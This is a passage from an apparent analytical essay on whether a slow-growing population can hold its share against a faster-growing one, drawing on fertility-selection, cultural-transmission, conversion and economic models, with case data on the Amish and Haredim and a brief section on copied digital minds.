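Under the same equation, Slow's fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its current level. This is because Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of events that happen independently at a steady average rate, which makes θ always exactly one child larger than f. If Slow began at two children per woman and no child died young, it would reach 2.7 after about 70 years. It would then be growing by 1% a year, as quickly as Fast did at the start.

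In the earlier calculation, the change took 1,400 years because the large families began as one in a million. Collins and Page's equation applies to differences in family size that already exist in any ordinary population, where some couples have no children and others have five.

Fertility can only rise in the equation, but Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that fertility in developed countries has not followed this pattern over the past half century. Collins and Page caution that they assume no new shocks or ways of living that reduce family size, and they list past examples, including women's entry into paid work and better contraception. Their result is best read as an estimate of how strongly selection would raise fertility if nothing opposed it.

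### Whether small families can last

In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) built the opposing pressure into their models. They separated a preference for small or large families, which children take from their parents, from a lifestyle, which people may also copy from others. People who would prefer a small family have nobody to imitate until someone shows that one is possible. Once the new lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among them and fertility falls. The simulations began with 80% of the population preferring small families, as *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains.

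The fall in fertility did not last. When children copied their parents' preferences faithfully, people who still wanted large families had more children than everyone else and eventually outnumbered them. In a second model, some children disagreed with their parents and fertility only partly recovered, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* Kolk and colleagues concluded that fertility stays low only if people keep inventing lifestyles with fewer children. They left out governments, mass media and limits on resources, all of which could matter a good deal to a population with an official policy of restraint.

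If they are right, Slow can't rely on one good argument for small families. The people it persuades have fewer children, so over the generations the descendants of those it didn't persuade replace them. Slow then needs a new argument that works on people the old one didn't persuade. Collins and Page make a similar point about future fertility in rich countries, where the growing part of the population has already kept its family size up despite careers, wealth and reliable contraception.

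Arenberg and colleagues show that selection can fail even without a stream of new lifestyles. They divide a population into women with higher and lower fertility, and count only daughters, so that one daughter per woman keeps numbers level. The higher-fertility women have F daughters each, and a proportion p of those daughters keep their mothers' habit. If nobody joins from outside, the higher-fertility group shrinks whenever

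p × F < 1.

In the worked example, the higher-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and pass on the habit to 80% of them. That leaves an average of 0.96 daughters who keep the habit, which is below replacement. The other women have only 0.33 daughters each, and the quarter of those who join the higher-fertility group are too few to make up the shortfall. In the long run, the population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though daughters clearly resemble their mothers.

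That is reassuring for someone worried about endless growth, but much less so for Slow. In the example's long-run solution, about three-quarters of the shrinking population belongs to the higher-fertility group, so selection has still changed its makeup. Slow wants to keep both its numbers and its attitude to family size, and a population can lose either one alone.

Slow can use the same condition to work out what share of a growing group's children must choose ordinary families for the group to stop growing. With a generation of 30 years, a group that grows by 1% a year has about 1.35 daughters per woman, so the share is at least 26%. The table shows what happens at other growth rates, assuming that the rest of Slow just replaces itself and none of its children join the group.

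| Children who keep the large-family habit | Group's yearly growth | Group's eventual share of Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | nearly all |
| 95% | 0.8% | 81% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 70% | −0.2% | close to zero |

In the 80% row, people with ordinary families remain a majority forever, because children who give up the habit keep joining them. But Slow as a whole ends up growing by 0.3% a year. The majority could offset this growth only temporarily by having fewer children, because the large-family group would keep growing regardless. Slow's population can stay constant in the long run only if more of that group's children give up the habit or the group has fewer children.

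Evidence from real populations gives Slow some hope. Arenberg and colleagues examined surveys from 48 mostly developing countries. In all but two, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. The number also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who describe themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

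However, when fertility falls by the same percentage in two groups, the ratio between them doesn't change, so religious families kept their relative advantage. Broad categories such as "rural" or "religious" can also hide a small sect that has very large families and loses few of its children. Such a sect would have to grow for a long time before it affected a national average. The Hutterites' average of nine children means about 4.5 daughters per woman. If all of them survived, a group like that would keep growing unless more than three-quarters of its children left.

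Selection also favors large-family groups that keep more of their children. An average loss of 26% across all such groups would not protect Slow if one group lost only 5%, because that group would grow fastest. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group with high fertility and few departures may yet arise. A group that held Darwin's creed against the pill would be an example. Slow's best protection against such a group is a culture attractive enough to win over children from even the most closed families.

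### Minds that can be copied

Human children differ from their parents because sexual reproduction shuffles genes and because they grow up among other people. A mind that runs on a computer could in principle avoid both causes. Bostrom suggests that an upload could compare a copy with the original several times before running it. He also suggests that error-correcting codes, which store enough redundant information to repair damage, could make copying errors negligible. Self-replicating machines could carry instructions encrypted so that almost any random change would stop the machine from working at all.

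Copying errors are the easy part of the problem. Suppose that every copy were faulty, and that each check missed one fault in a thousand, independently of the others. Four checks would let through one faulty copy in a trillion. If Slow consisted of 10 million uploads and replaced each once a year, a faulty copy would get through about once in 100,000 years.

Artificial minds could also keep old values in force. Assadi notes that people's values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system able to do nearly all human work need not age, could keep copies of itself, and might restore an earlier version of itself if its goals had drifted. If such systems enforced a society's rules and kept the same goals, the society might hold its values indefinitely. Assadi also says competition could change digital minds quickly, as their makers modified them to concentrate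 better or enjoy work more. A modification meant to improve performance might also change what a mind wants.

Bostrom's main objection to relying on accurate copying is that even a perfect copy changes as it learns, grows up and meets new ideas. It may also gain new abilities or exchange parts with other minds, and the resulting mind may behave in ways nobody predicted from its parts. Checking that a copy matches its original on the first day therefore does not show what it will want after a century of experience.

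Slow could try to prevent these changes too. Bostrom thinks that success might require banning individual experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation of society, and he finds such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. If Kolk and colleagues are right, it would be an especially poor choice for humans, because a society that forbids new ways of living can't invent new reasons to have small families.

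Even a complete ban would come too late if some of the first members already wanted as many copies of themselves as possible. Bostrom is sure that at least some people alive today would make many copies if they could. He sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical, and concludes that preventing unwanted types from arising can only supplement other measures, in cases where the harm is clear and prevention is easy.

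He does mention a less drastic precaution, which he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, a mind gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of its earlier self, the power to undo the change within a set period. This overseer reverses any change the original mind would not have approved of. The mind can keep learning and enhancing itself, but the pact depends on the overseer recognising a bad change in time, and a slow drift over many small steps may never look bad enough to reverse.

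For a civilisation that spreads through space, Bostrom suggests raising the standard of checking as technology improves, so that the chance of a disloyal descendant approaches zero. Slow's checks would also have to improve quickly enough to keep the total risk across all generations small. If the risk is 1% in the first generation, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and a failure is eventually certain. If the risk instead halves every generation, the total stays below 2%.

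A population that tests every copy before releasing it uses time and computing power that a less careful rival can put into making more copies. Testing to preserve restraint may therefore widen the growth gap with Fast.

### How much policing restraint needs

Bostrom's preferred alternative is to let different types arise but change which of them prosper, by taxing traits that threaten a way of life and subsidising valued ones. Slow could charge parents for the costs a third child imposes on everyone else. Darwin had doubts, but he thought taxation could influence a country's numbers for a time, and he credited family allowances with reversing France's decline. A tax would deal with the incentive Hardin described, but it would not end selection, because the people who want children most would pay it and still have more of them. Slow might have to keep raising the rate.

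A fixed limit on each couple is stronger. If everyone had the same number of children, even a strong wish for more would bring no advantage, so it would not spread. Enforcement would not have to be perfect. If Slow prevented nine-tenths of the extra births in its large families, their advantage would fall from 1% a year to a little over 0.1%. Starting at one in a million, they would need about 12,000 years to become half the population.

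A strict limit of two children would still make Slow shrink, since some people have one child or none. Slow could prevent this by letting them transfer their unused allowance to others. Its total population would then stay constant, but a growing share would be people who want large families and would like to abolish the limit, so support for the limit would fall.

For human beings, stable restraint seems to depend more on policing births than beliefs. Slow needs to count children, keep large families from passing on too much of the cost of raising them, and keep its schools and social life open to those children so that enough of them choose smaller families. This still interferes with one of the most personal decisions people make, and if a sect refused all of it, Slow would have to either coerce the sect or let it grow. But the change takes centuries, so a census every ten years would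 give Slow ample warning to correct a rule that was too weak or too harsh.

Slow would have far less room for error if its members were copied minds. If one mind in a million began to double every ten days while the rest kept their numbers constant, its descendants would make up half the population in about 200 days, provided they could get the hardware. A yearly census would come too late, so Slow would have to control access to computers and approve each copy before it ran.

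## Counting the people who change sides

Slow can also replace its members by winning over people who grew up in Fast. The Shakers, a Christian sect that came from England to America in 1774, were celibate, so every member was either a convert or a child the sect had taken in. The sect grew to several thousand members in the nineteenth century and has outlasted its founders by about two hundred years, though only a handful of members remain.

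### A model with converts

Suppose that births and deaths change Slow's numbers at a yearly rate a and Fast's at a yearly rate b. Each year a fraction d of Fast's members joins Slow, adopts its values and has families of its size. Nobody moves the other way. Then

S′ = aS + dF

F′ = (b − d)F,

where S′ and F′ are the yearly changes in the two populations. Fast grows at the rate b − d, and Slow grows at the rate a + d(F/S). The smaller Slow is compared with Fast, the more its converts add to its growth rate. Its share therefore falls only until the two growth rates are equal, which happens when

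S/(S + F) = d/(b − a).

This holds if d is less than b − a. If d is larger, Slow grows faster than Fast whatever their sizes, and Fast's share falls to zero.

For example, suppose Slow shrinks by 0.5% a year through births and deaths while Fast grows by 3%, and 1% of Fast joins Slow each year. Slow's share settles at 1/3.5, or about 29%, wherever it starts. At that point converts add 2.5% a year to Slow, so both populations grow by 2%. Without converts, Slow's share would fall towards zero.

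In the running example, where Slow's births match its deaths and Fast grows by 1% a year, Slow could remain half of the combined population if 0.5% of Fast joined it each year. That is 50,000 people in the first year. But Slow would then grow by 0.5% a year instead of staying the same size. To keep both its size and its share, Slow would need to have fewer children and attract enough converts to stop Fast's growth. If Slow would shrink by 1% a year without converts, and 1% of Fast joined it each year, both populations would stay at 10 million. With generations of 30 years, those rates correspond to about 1.5 children per woman in Slow and 2.7 in Fast.

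A Slow population like this depends on converts from among Fast's surplus children. In the 29% example, Slow grows more than sevenfold in a century while the descendants of its original members fall to 61% of the original number, so they end up as only about 8% of Slow. If Slow persuaded all of Fast to have small families too, the growth gap would close and the remaining members of Fast would gradually convert. The combined population would then halve about every 140 years.

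Slow's share falls considerably if some of its people also join Fast. In the running example, if 0.2% of Slow joined Fast each year while 0.5% of Fast joined Slow, Slow would settle at 38% of the combined population instead of 50%.

### Why small groups work harder to keep their children

The model treats d as a fixed number, but parents can influence it. In *Beyond the Melting Pot*, Bisin and Verdier (2000) analysed how families pass on ethnic and religious traits. They concluded that minorities put more into teaching their children the group's ways and search harder for marriage partners within the group. As a result, the smaller group generally survives alongside the larger one.

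The lecture notes *Cultural Transmission* set out the reasoning. A parent succeeds in passing on a trait directly with probability τ, which rises with the effort the parent makes. If that fails, the child copies someone at random from the whole society. Let q be the share of people who already have the parent's trait, and let Δ measure how much the parent minds the child growing up with the other one. The parent increases τ until

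(1 − q)Δ = c′(τ),

where c′(τ) is the cost of a little more success. Parents in a large majority can leave the job to society, because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the majority's trait anyway. Minority parents can't.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, both groups care equally about passing on their traits, and the burden on parents rises with the square of their effort. If minority parents pass their traits directly to 45% of their children, majority parents do so with 5%. After children also pick up traits from the wider population, the minority keeps about half of its children and the majority keeps about 90%. But with equal family sizes, the majority has nine times as many children, so it loses more of them than the minority does, and the minority grows to 13.6% of the population in one generation.

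The simplest version of the model gives each parent one child. If parents in Fast instead have k times as many children as parents in Slow, and the other assumptions stay the same, Slow's share settles at 1/(1 + k). A growth gap of 1% a year makes k about 1.35 over a 30-year generation, so Slow would permanently keep 43% of the combined population. If Fast's parents also minded losing a child to the other side three times as much as Slow's did, Slow would keep only 20%.

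This result is encouraging for Slow, but it depends on children copying strangers from the whole society. In a later paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) found that different traits coexist when family teaching and the influence of society are substitutes, so that parents do more where society does less. A child in a closed village has few outsiders to copy, so parents there may lose very few children to the other side without trying especially hard.

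### What converts bring with them

People who change sides may bring some of their old inclinations with them. *Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn, 2011) models a society in which religious people have more children purely because of their culture, while a gene makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. Collins explains in *Heritability of religion and fertility* that when people leave a religious group, the group ends up smaller than it would have been, possibly much smaller, but the leavers take the gene with them and it spreads among the non-religious as well.

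How fast the gene spreads depends on the difference in family size. If religious people have two or three times as many children as others, the population changes greatly within five to ten generations. Even when half of the religious group's children left the group, the gene reached most of the population within 20 generations. With 1.3 times as many children, the gene might take several hundred generations to spread from a small minority to most of the population.

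Fast's advantage over Slow is close to the last case, so an inherited attraction to Fast's way of life would take thousands of years to spread through Slow. It would matter much sooner if Fast's families were three times as large. Slow would then take in many people who had left Fast and whose children were unusually likely to go back. But the religiosity gene is a simplifying assumption, and the model doesn't show how strong any such inclination is.

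Rowthorn found that the gene would eventually predominate as long as religious people had children mainly with one another. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* (Creanza, Fogarty and Feldman, 2012) varies how strongly people prefer partners like themselves and allows some children to differ from both parents. In one example, a couple who shared a trait had a 5% chance of raising a child without it, and all four combinations of two traits survived, whatever their starting numbers. When no child could differ from two like-minded parents, one combination usually took over. A small, steady flow of people who change sides can therefore prevent one way of life from replacing the others.

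### Groups that keep most of their children

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, gain few converts. The demographer Cory Anderson, who analysed records of about 263,000 Amish people, told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average. About 85% of people born Amish stay. He found only 154 people who had joined from outside in the past 70 or 80 years, so almost everyone who changes sides is leaving.

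Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates the Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, which is growth of about 3.1% a year, net of people who left. Growth in the latest year was 2.5%, although a difference between two yearly estimates is not very reliable.

About half of the Amish are under 20, and in a population growing this fast, roughly 2% of members turn 20 each year. If 15% of those who turn 20 leave, the Amish lose about 0.3% of their population a year, which is a rough value for d. With this value and no growth among other Americans, the conversion model gives the rest of the country an eventual share of only about 9%. But at their average growth rate since 2017, the Amish would need some 215 years just to match today's population of the United States, and few demographic trends last that long.

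*Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) reports that Israel has 1.45 million Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, who make up 14.3% of the population and are growing by about 4.2% a year. Their fertility fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, while other Jewish women had 2.2. If generations were 30 years long and nobody left, fertility between 6.5 and 7.5 would produce growth of roughly 3.9% to 4.4% a year. The actual rate is within that range, which suggests that few more people leave the Haredim than join them.

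Other estimates are lower. According to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*, the Haredi Institute for Public Affairs counted 1.26 million Haredim in late 2024 and put their fertility at 6.1 children per woman, the lowest in 43 years. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* expects it to fall to 4.3.

The Hutterites' average of nine children, which Bostrom cites, comes from a study published in 1953. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives more recent estimates of about five children for the Hutterites, Amish and Old Order Mennonites, and reports that some members of these groups now use contraception.

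A fall from nine children to five is large, but five is still enough for rapid growth. The next table shows the proportion of children who would have to leave for each group to stop growing, assuming that half the children are girls, all of them survive and nobody joins.

| Group | Children per woman | Departures that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| Haredim, 2021–2023 | 6.5 | 69% |
| Amish | 6.1 | 67% |
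| Hutterites, Amish and Old Order Mennonites, recent estimates | 5 | 60% |
| Haredim, Taub Center forecast | 4.3 | 53% |

The Amish lose about 15%, so departures would have to more than quadruple to stop their growth at present family sizes. If their families became smaller, a smaller rise in departures would be enough.

### Whether insular groups will inherit the future

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted that religious people would become a growing share of humanity, because the most devout have the largest families and keep enough of their children in the faith. Hanson made a narrower prediction in *The Insular Fertile Future*. He doubted that fertile groups could keep growing if many of their young people left for the dominant culture, where families are small, so he expected the eventual winners to be both highly fertile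 and insular enough that few of their children wanted to leave. In a later post, *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he wrote that only a few groups worldwide had achieved this in recent centuries, but that one or more of them would probably take over by outbreeding everyone else.

The usual reply is that retention falls as such groups grow and deal more with outsiders. The Retrospective checked Kaufmann's predictions about a decade after he made them, and most of the American groups he had named fit this pattern. Kaufmann cited a projection of 63 million Mormons in 2080, based on growth of 30% a decade. But membership grew about 18%, from 14.1 million in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020, and the number of new children in the church fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019. Evangelical Protestants declined, especially among the young. Fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers called themselves Catholic,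 and almost a third had no religious affiliation.

Older evidence also supports the reply. Religious families in Europe and the United States have had more children than secular ones for centuries, yet the secular share of the population grew. In the conversion model, the slower-growing group's share rises whenever it is below d/(b − a), so the secular share could rise for a long time without secular people ever replacing religious ones.

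The reply works less well for the most closed groups, which are the ones Hanson had in mind. The Retrospective treats the Haredim, the Amish and groups similar to the Amish as the main exceptions to the general decline. Regular internet use among Haredim rose from 28% in 2008 to 69% in Cahaner and Malach's latest figures, and more of them took jobs, but the Retrospective found no clear effect on their fertility or retention. Most young men the Israeli army counts as Haredi recruits no longer consider themselves Haredi, but this doesn't show that service draws people away, since those who have already left are more likely to enlist.

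Among the Amish, retention seems to have risen while the population grew, which suggests that growth alone doesn't make people leave. A commenter on the Retrospective quotes Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, who put recent departures at 10–15% of young people, compared with 18–24% in the past. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites Steven Nolt, director of Elizabethtown's centre for Anabaptist studies, for evidence that retention has increased over the past century.

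The Amish may yet have to give up farming, because farmland is becoming harder for them to afford. Those who farm have larger families than those who don't. So far they have responded by moving. Elizabethtown College counted 43 new settlements in the past year and none that dissolved. The Amish move partly for cheap farmland and rural isolation, but a group of 100 million people would need cities, where its children would meet many more outsiders.

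Forecasts of this kind can also fail because family sizes change, even if nobody converts. *Israel 2025* (Weinreb, 2025) reports that fertility among Muslim women in Israel fell from 3.29 children in 2016 to 2.71 in 2025, and is now about 0.4 below that of Jewish women. Anyone who had projected the earlier growth of Israel's Muslims forward a century would have been wrong about which group was gaining ground. Tercatin, in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*, reports an Israel Democracy Institute projection that covers only 25 years. This shorter projection is safer because many of the parents of 2050 are already alive, although it still depends on how many of them remain Haredi.

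Kaufmann's general forecast looks too confident about religion within rich countries. Hanson's is harder to dismiss because a few closed groups are enough for it to come true, even if more open ones decline.

### How the flow of converts can dry up

The communities in Fast that lose the fewest people grow fastest, as the large-family groups do inside Slow, so the average rate of conversion falls even if no community changes its habits.

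In the example where Slow held 29%, suppose that half of Fast's members live in open communities that lose 1.8% of their people to Slow each year. The other half live in closed communities that lose 0.2%, so the average is still 1% at first. With births and deaths adding 3% a year in both, the open communities grow by 1.2% a year and the closed ones by 2.8%. After a century the closed communities make up 83% of Fast, and only about 0.47% of Fast joins Slow each year. That rate eventually approaches 0.2%, and Slow's share falls to about 6%.

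Similar sorting may happen inside a single community. Harpending and Cochran argue that the Amish who leave are the ones least suited to Amish life, so each generation of parents is better suited to it than the last. The Amish descend almost entirely from about 200 eighteenth-century founders, and very few outsiders have joined to offset this selection. If Harpending and Cochran are right, Slow's first converts from Fast would be the easiest to win.

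The historical evidence has other possible explanations. Another commenter on the Retrospective suggests that the Amish may stay because the outside world appeals to them less than it used to. The post's writer replies that selection may favour traits such as conformity and devotion to the community more than a desire for children. A population of conformists would keep having large families only as long as the community expected it. If more expensive land or stricter school laws changed that expectation, fertility could fall quickly across the whole group.

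Bisin and Verdier's argument is another reason to doubt that Fast would stay closed forever. Parents in a small minority guard their children closely because the surrounding society would otherwise convert them. As Fast becomes the majority, its parents have less to fear and should make less effort, so more of their children may leave. Amish retention of 85% in a country where hardly anyone is Amish is therefore weak evidence of what retention would be if most people were. But those departures would help Slow only after it had become a minority.

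Slow can also affect how hard it is to leave Fast. Only 16% of Haredi boys take any of Israel's school-leaving exams, compared with 86% of boys in the state and state-religious schools, and someone without qualifications will find it harder to make a living outside the community. Cahaner and Malach think greater state support probably explains why the number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. By funding closed institutions, a majority may be reducing the number of people who leave them to join it. If Slow and Fast share a state, Slow could require all children to learn enough to work anywhere, although Fast's parents might see this as an attempt to take their children.

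If the two populations live in separate states, Slow has little say over Fast's schools and must offer converts somewhere to live. Admitting them means opening the borders that protected Slow when land was scarce, which would also let in people who want Slow's land but not its way of life. Slow would have to tell converts from other applicants, and it might not know whether it had chosen well until their children grew up.

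## Working out whether numbers bring wealth and political control

If few people change sides and the growth gap stays at 1% a year, Fast reaches 100 million members after about 230 years while Slow still has 10 million. The argument assumes that Fast will then be more powerful, but that depends on how much its extra members earn, own and control.

### Land and labour

Suppose each population owns half of the land and nobody sells or seizes any. When Fast becomes ten times as numerous as Slow, Slow still owns half, so it has ten times as much land per person as Fast. If all income came from land, Fast's growth would not reduce Slow's share of income.

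But most people live mainly by working. Suppose landowners receive 30% of total income and workers 70%, with the same wage for everyone. Slow collects half of the income from land (15% of the total) and one-eleventh of the wages (about 6%), so its share of all income has fallen from 50% to about 21%. The table shows how much this result depends on labour's share of income.

| Labour's share of income | Slow's share of income | Average income in Slow, compared with Fast |
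|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10 times as high |
| 30% | 38% | 6.1 times |
| 50% | 30% | 4.2 times |
| 70% | 21% | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 13% | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 9% | the same |

Land's share of income is probably below 30% in a modern economy. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) calls one-third a generous estimate even for farming societies, because landlords usually take less than half of a sharecropper's harvest. One of his illustrations gives labour 60%, land 10% and capital, such as machines and buildings, 30%. Under that division, Slow would receive about 25% of total income if it kept half of both the land and the capital, but only 13% if it kept half of the land while capital was spread in proportion to population.

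A smaller share can still be a larger income. Kremer writes total output as

Y = Ap^αT^(1−α),

where A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land and α is labour's share. With α at 0.7 and no change in technology, raising the combined population from 20 million to 110 million multiplies output by about 3.3. Slow's 21% is then worth about 40% more than its original half. Rents more than triple, but wages fall by 40% because more people are working the same land. Slow's landowners would gain from Fast's growth and its landless workers would lose, so Slow might not even agree that Fast was a threat.

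Slow's gain comes from letting about 45 million members of Fast work on its land. If Slow closed its borders, it would forgo this gain, so its income would stay as it was and its share of the total would fall to about 17%.

### Saving and investment

People can create new capital by saving, so a population that starts with half of all capital won't necessarily keep that share. Trade moves wealth towards people who save more or invest better, a process economists call market selection. Blume and Easley showed in 1992, and summarise in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), that a trader does best by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing investments among possible outcomes according to their true probabilities. If only one trader does this, that trader eventually owns all the wealth.

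Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, express the two advantages as a survival index,

ln β − I.

Here β measures patience, and in the simplest example it is the fraction of wealth that a trader saves each year. The term I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and it is zero when the beliefs are exactly right. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's ends up with almost nothing.

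Suppose both populations judge risks correctly. Slow spends 3% of its wealth each year, and Fast spends 4% because Fast has more children to raise. Slow's wealth then grows by about 1% a year relative to Fast's. If they start level, after about 210 years Slow owns nine-tenths of all wealth but makes up only 11% of the combined population.

Poor judgement could easily undo this. If Slow gave a 60% chance to an event that happened in half of all years, and invested on that belief, its index would fall by 0.02. That is about twice what it gains by saving more, so Fast would slowly take over Slow's wealth. Skill can also make up for a lower saving rate. In the simulations in *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules*, the better investors could save somewhat less than their rivals and still dominate the market.

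These results favour Slow too much, because the traders in the model live forever and have no children. Treating the cost of raising children as ordinary spending leaves out the wages those children later earn. Blume and Easley also warn that their conclusions may not hold if the total supply of goods grows too quickly.

A simple growth calculation can include the wages. Suppose that owners of capital receive 30% of income and workers 70%, and that each population saves a fixed fraction of everything it earns. As Fast's workforce grows, Slow's wages eventually become a negligible part of the total. From then on, Slow keeps a constant share x of the capital only if its saving rate is

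(1 − cx)/[c(1 − x)]

times Fast's, where c is capital's share of income. To keep half of the capital, Slow would have to save about 5.7 times as large a fraction of its income as Fast did. If Fast saved 10%, Slow would need to save 57%. At anything below 33%, its share would fall towards zero.

Slow needs such high saving rates because Fast gains new workers every year, who save from their wages, while Slow has to increase its wealth from the returns on what it already owns. Smaller families make saving easier, but probably not by enough. The market selection models show that thrift can slow the loss of wealth share, and even reverse it for a time. But thrift alone would be unlikely to protect Slow's share if Fast's workforce never stopped growing.

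*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) found that markets may also fail to reward thrift and good judgement when they are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade against every risk. Suppose that Fast's members are too optimistic about land and bid up its price. Slow's members might each rationally respond by saving less and spending more now, but Slow would gradually lose its wealth to people who had judged land badly.

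### More people, more inventions

Fast's members will also invent things. Kremer argues that a larger population makes faster technological progress because it contains more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. In his basic model, each person is equally likely to invent something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If the two populations shared no ideas, then once Fast had 100 million members, its technology would improve ten times as quickly as Slow's.

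Crowding might cancel this advantage by making Fast poorer, since people in poor countries tend to invent less. Kremer calculates that if land's share of income is one-third, doubling the population on the same land lowers income per head by about a fifth. The larger population would then produce fewer inventions only if that fall in income made each person less than half as inventive.

Kremer compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If population mattered, the larger regions should have developed faster because they started with more people. By about 1500, the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked some tools that people on the Australian mainland used, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of this exact ranking at 1 in 120 if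 technology had nothing to do with initial population.

Five regions are a small sample, and large landmasses also tend to have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate. The basic model predicts a much lower density in the Americas than Kremer's estimate for 1500. The comparison makes it likely that isolation holds small populations back, but it can't show by how much.

Some small societies have lost skills they once had. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* explains that a complex technique known to only a few people can disappear if they die or fail to teach all of it. Kremer notes that the Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. But Tasmania had no more than about 5,000 people, and a population of 10 million is unlikely to lose skills this way.

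Slow is more likely to suffer from a lack of new ideas. Kremer discusses a variant by the economist Charles Jones in which each percentage improvement gets harder as technology advances. The percentage rate of progress then keeps slowing in an isolated population of constant size, but can hold steady in one that keeps growing. Slow would fall behind Fast in skill and technology per head as well as in numbers, so the two would no longer be equally capable.

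Both problems largely disappear if ideas cross the border. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire, which had more people. Belgium is rich because its people have the education and institutions to use inventions made elsewhere, and he points out that a country can benefit from such inventions even when they take a long time to arrive. If technology improved by 2% a year and reached Slow 20 years late, Slow's technology would stay about a third less productive than Fast's.

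Kremer suggests that some countries may prefer to let their citizens choose small families while using technology invented abroad. Slow could do the same, and could sell its products in Fast's growing market. It could get most of these benefits while keeping out settlers, as long as it let in books, machines and other goods. But Slow would then depend on Fast, which might one day keep its discoveries secret, especially those with military uses.

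### Three ways a free market can fail

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value a less competitive way of life could preserve it simply by paying for it in a free market.

Each person may leave others to pay. Suppose Slow has 10 million members, each of whom would give $1,000 to know that its way of life would still exist in 200 years, and a conservation fund could make sure of it for $1 billion. The fund would be worth ten times its cost of $100 per person. But a member who gave $1 would produce about $10 of benefit for the whole population and personally receive only a millionth of a dollar of it. Many would keep their money even though they wanted the fund to succeed.

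Land sales create a similar problem. A farmer in Slow who sells to a buyer from Fast receives the whole price, while everyone in Slow shares the harm of having less territory. If Slow's owners sold 0.5% of their remaining land to Fast each year, Slow would lose half its land in about 140 years, even though every sale was voluntary. Slow would still be as rich if the sellers invested the money, but it would have fewer places to live in its own way. A government could tax everyone to finance the fund or forbid sales to outsiders. Either policy is simple if Slow has its own state, but needs Fast's consent in a shared one.

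The children of Slow's landowners may also adopt Fast's way of life. They would still inherit the land, so even perfectly secure property rights would not ensure that it continued to support Slow's values. A trust could require future owners to live as Slow does, but later trustees would decide what that meant.

Bostrom's remaining reason is that owners may lose their property through coups, many small robberies, or governments that pass laws favouring one side. Each side could rob the other, but he expects resources to flow towards the more productive one. Fast is no more productive per head than Slow, so it would have to rely on its numbers to win a fight or an election.

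### Votes and taxes

In a shared state where every adult has a vote, Fast gains a majority as soon as its extra children grow up. With a growth gap of 1% a year, it would have two-thirds of the adults after about 90 years. Many constitutions let two-thirds of the legislature change the rules, including those that protect property.

Suppose the state takes 30% of everybody's income and divides the money equally among all 110 million people. Slow's share of total income falls from 21% to about 18%. Even a 100% tax would only lower it to 9%, which is Slow's share of the population. To push Slow's income share below that, Fast would need laws that singled out Slow, such as special taxes or a ban on owning land.

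Taxes on wealth matter more over long periods because their effects accumulate. In the earlier example, Slow saved enough to gain about 1% a year on Fast. A yearly tax of 1% on Slow's wealth alone would cancel that gain. Ordinary public spending can have a similar effect without any hostility toward Slow. If the state funds schools and healthcare from general taxation, Slow's members help pay for Fast's larger families, and so for the population growth that lets Fast outvote them.

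But Fast may not vote as a bloc. If its voters divided evenly between two parties, Slow's tenth of the electorate could decide which of them governed. Bostrom similarly expects a general war for resources to involve shifting alliances that include members of both types, not one grand coalition against another. Some members of the weaker type might negotiate good terms with the eventual winners. Members of Fast who own a lot of property would also have a reason to oppose seizing Slow's, since theirs could be seized next.

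Slow's members can move money, patents and skills abroad if taxes become too heavy, but they can't move land. In the land and labour example, land is therefore both the asset that best protects Slow's income against Fast's numbers and the easiest one for a majority to take.

From a separate state, Fast would have to buy Slow's property, persuade Slow to share it or take it by force.

### Greg's prediction of a rich minority

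Victorian writers argued over whether a slow-growing group could keep its wealth. In *On the Failure of 'Natural Selection' in the Case of Man* (1868), the English essayist William Rathbone Greg imagined a country that began with a thousand Saxons and a thousand Celts. He predicted that after a dozen generations five-sixths of the people would be Celts, but the remaining Saxons would have five-sixths of the property and power. Charles Darwin quoted the passage in *The Descent of Man* (1871).

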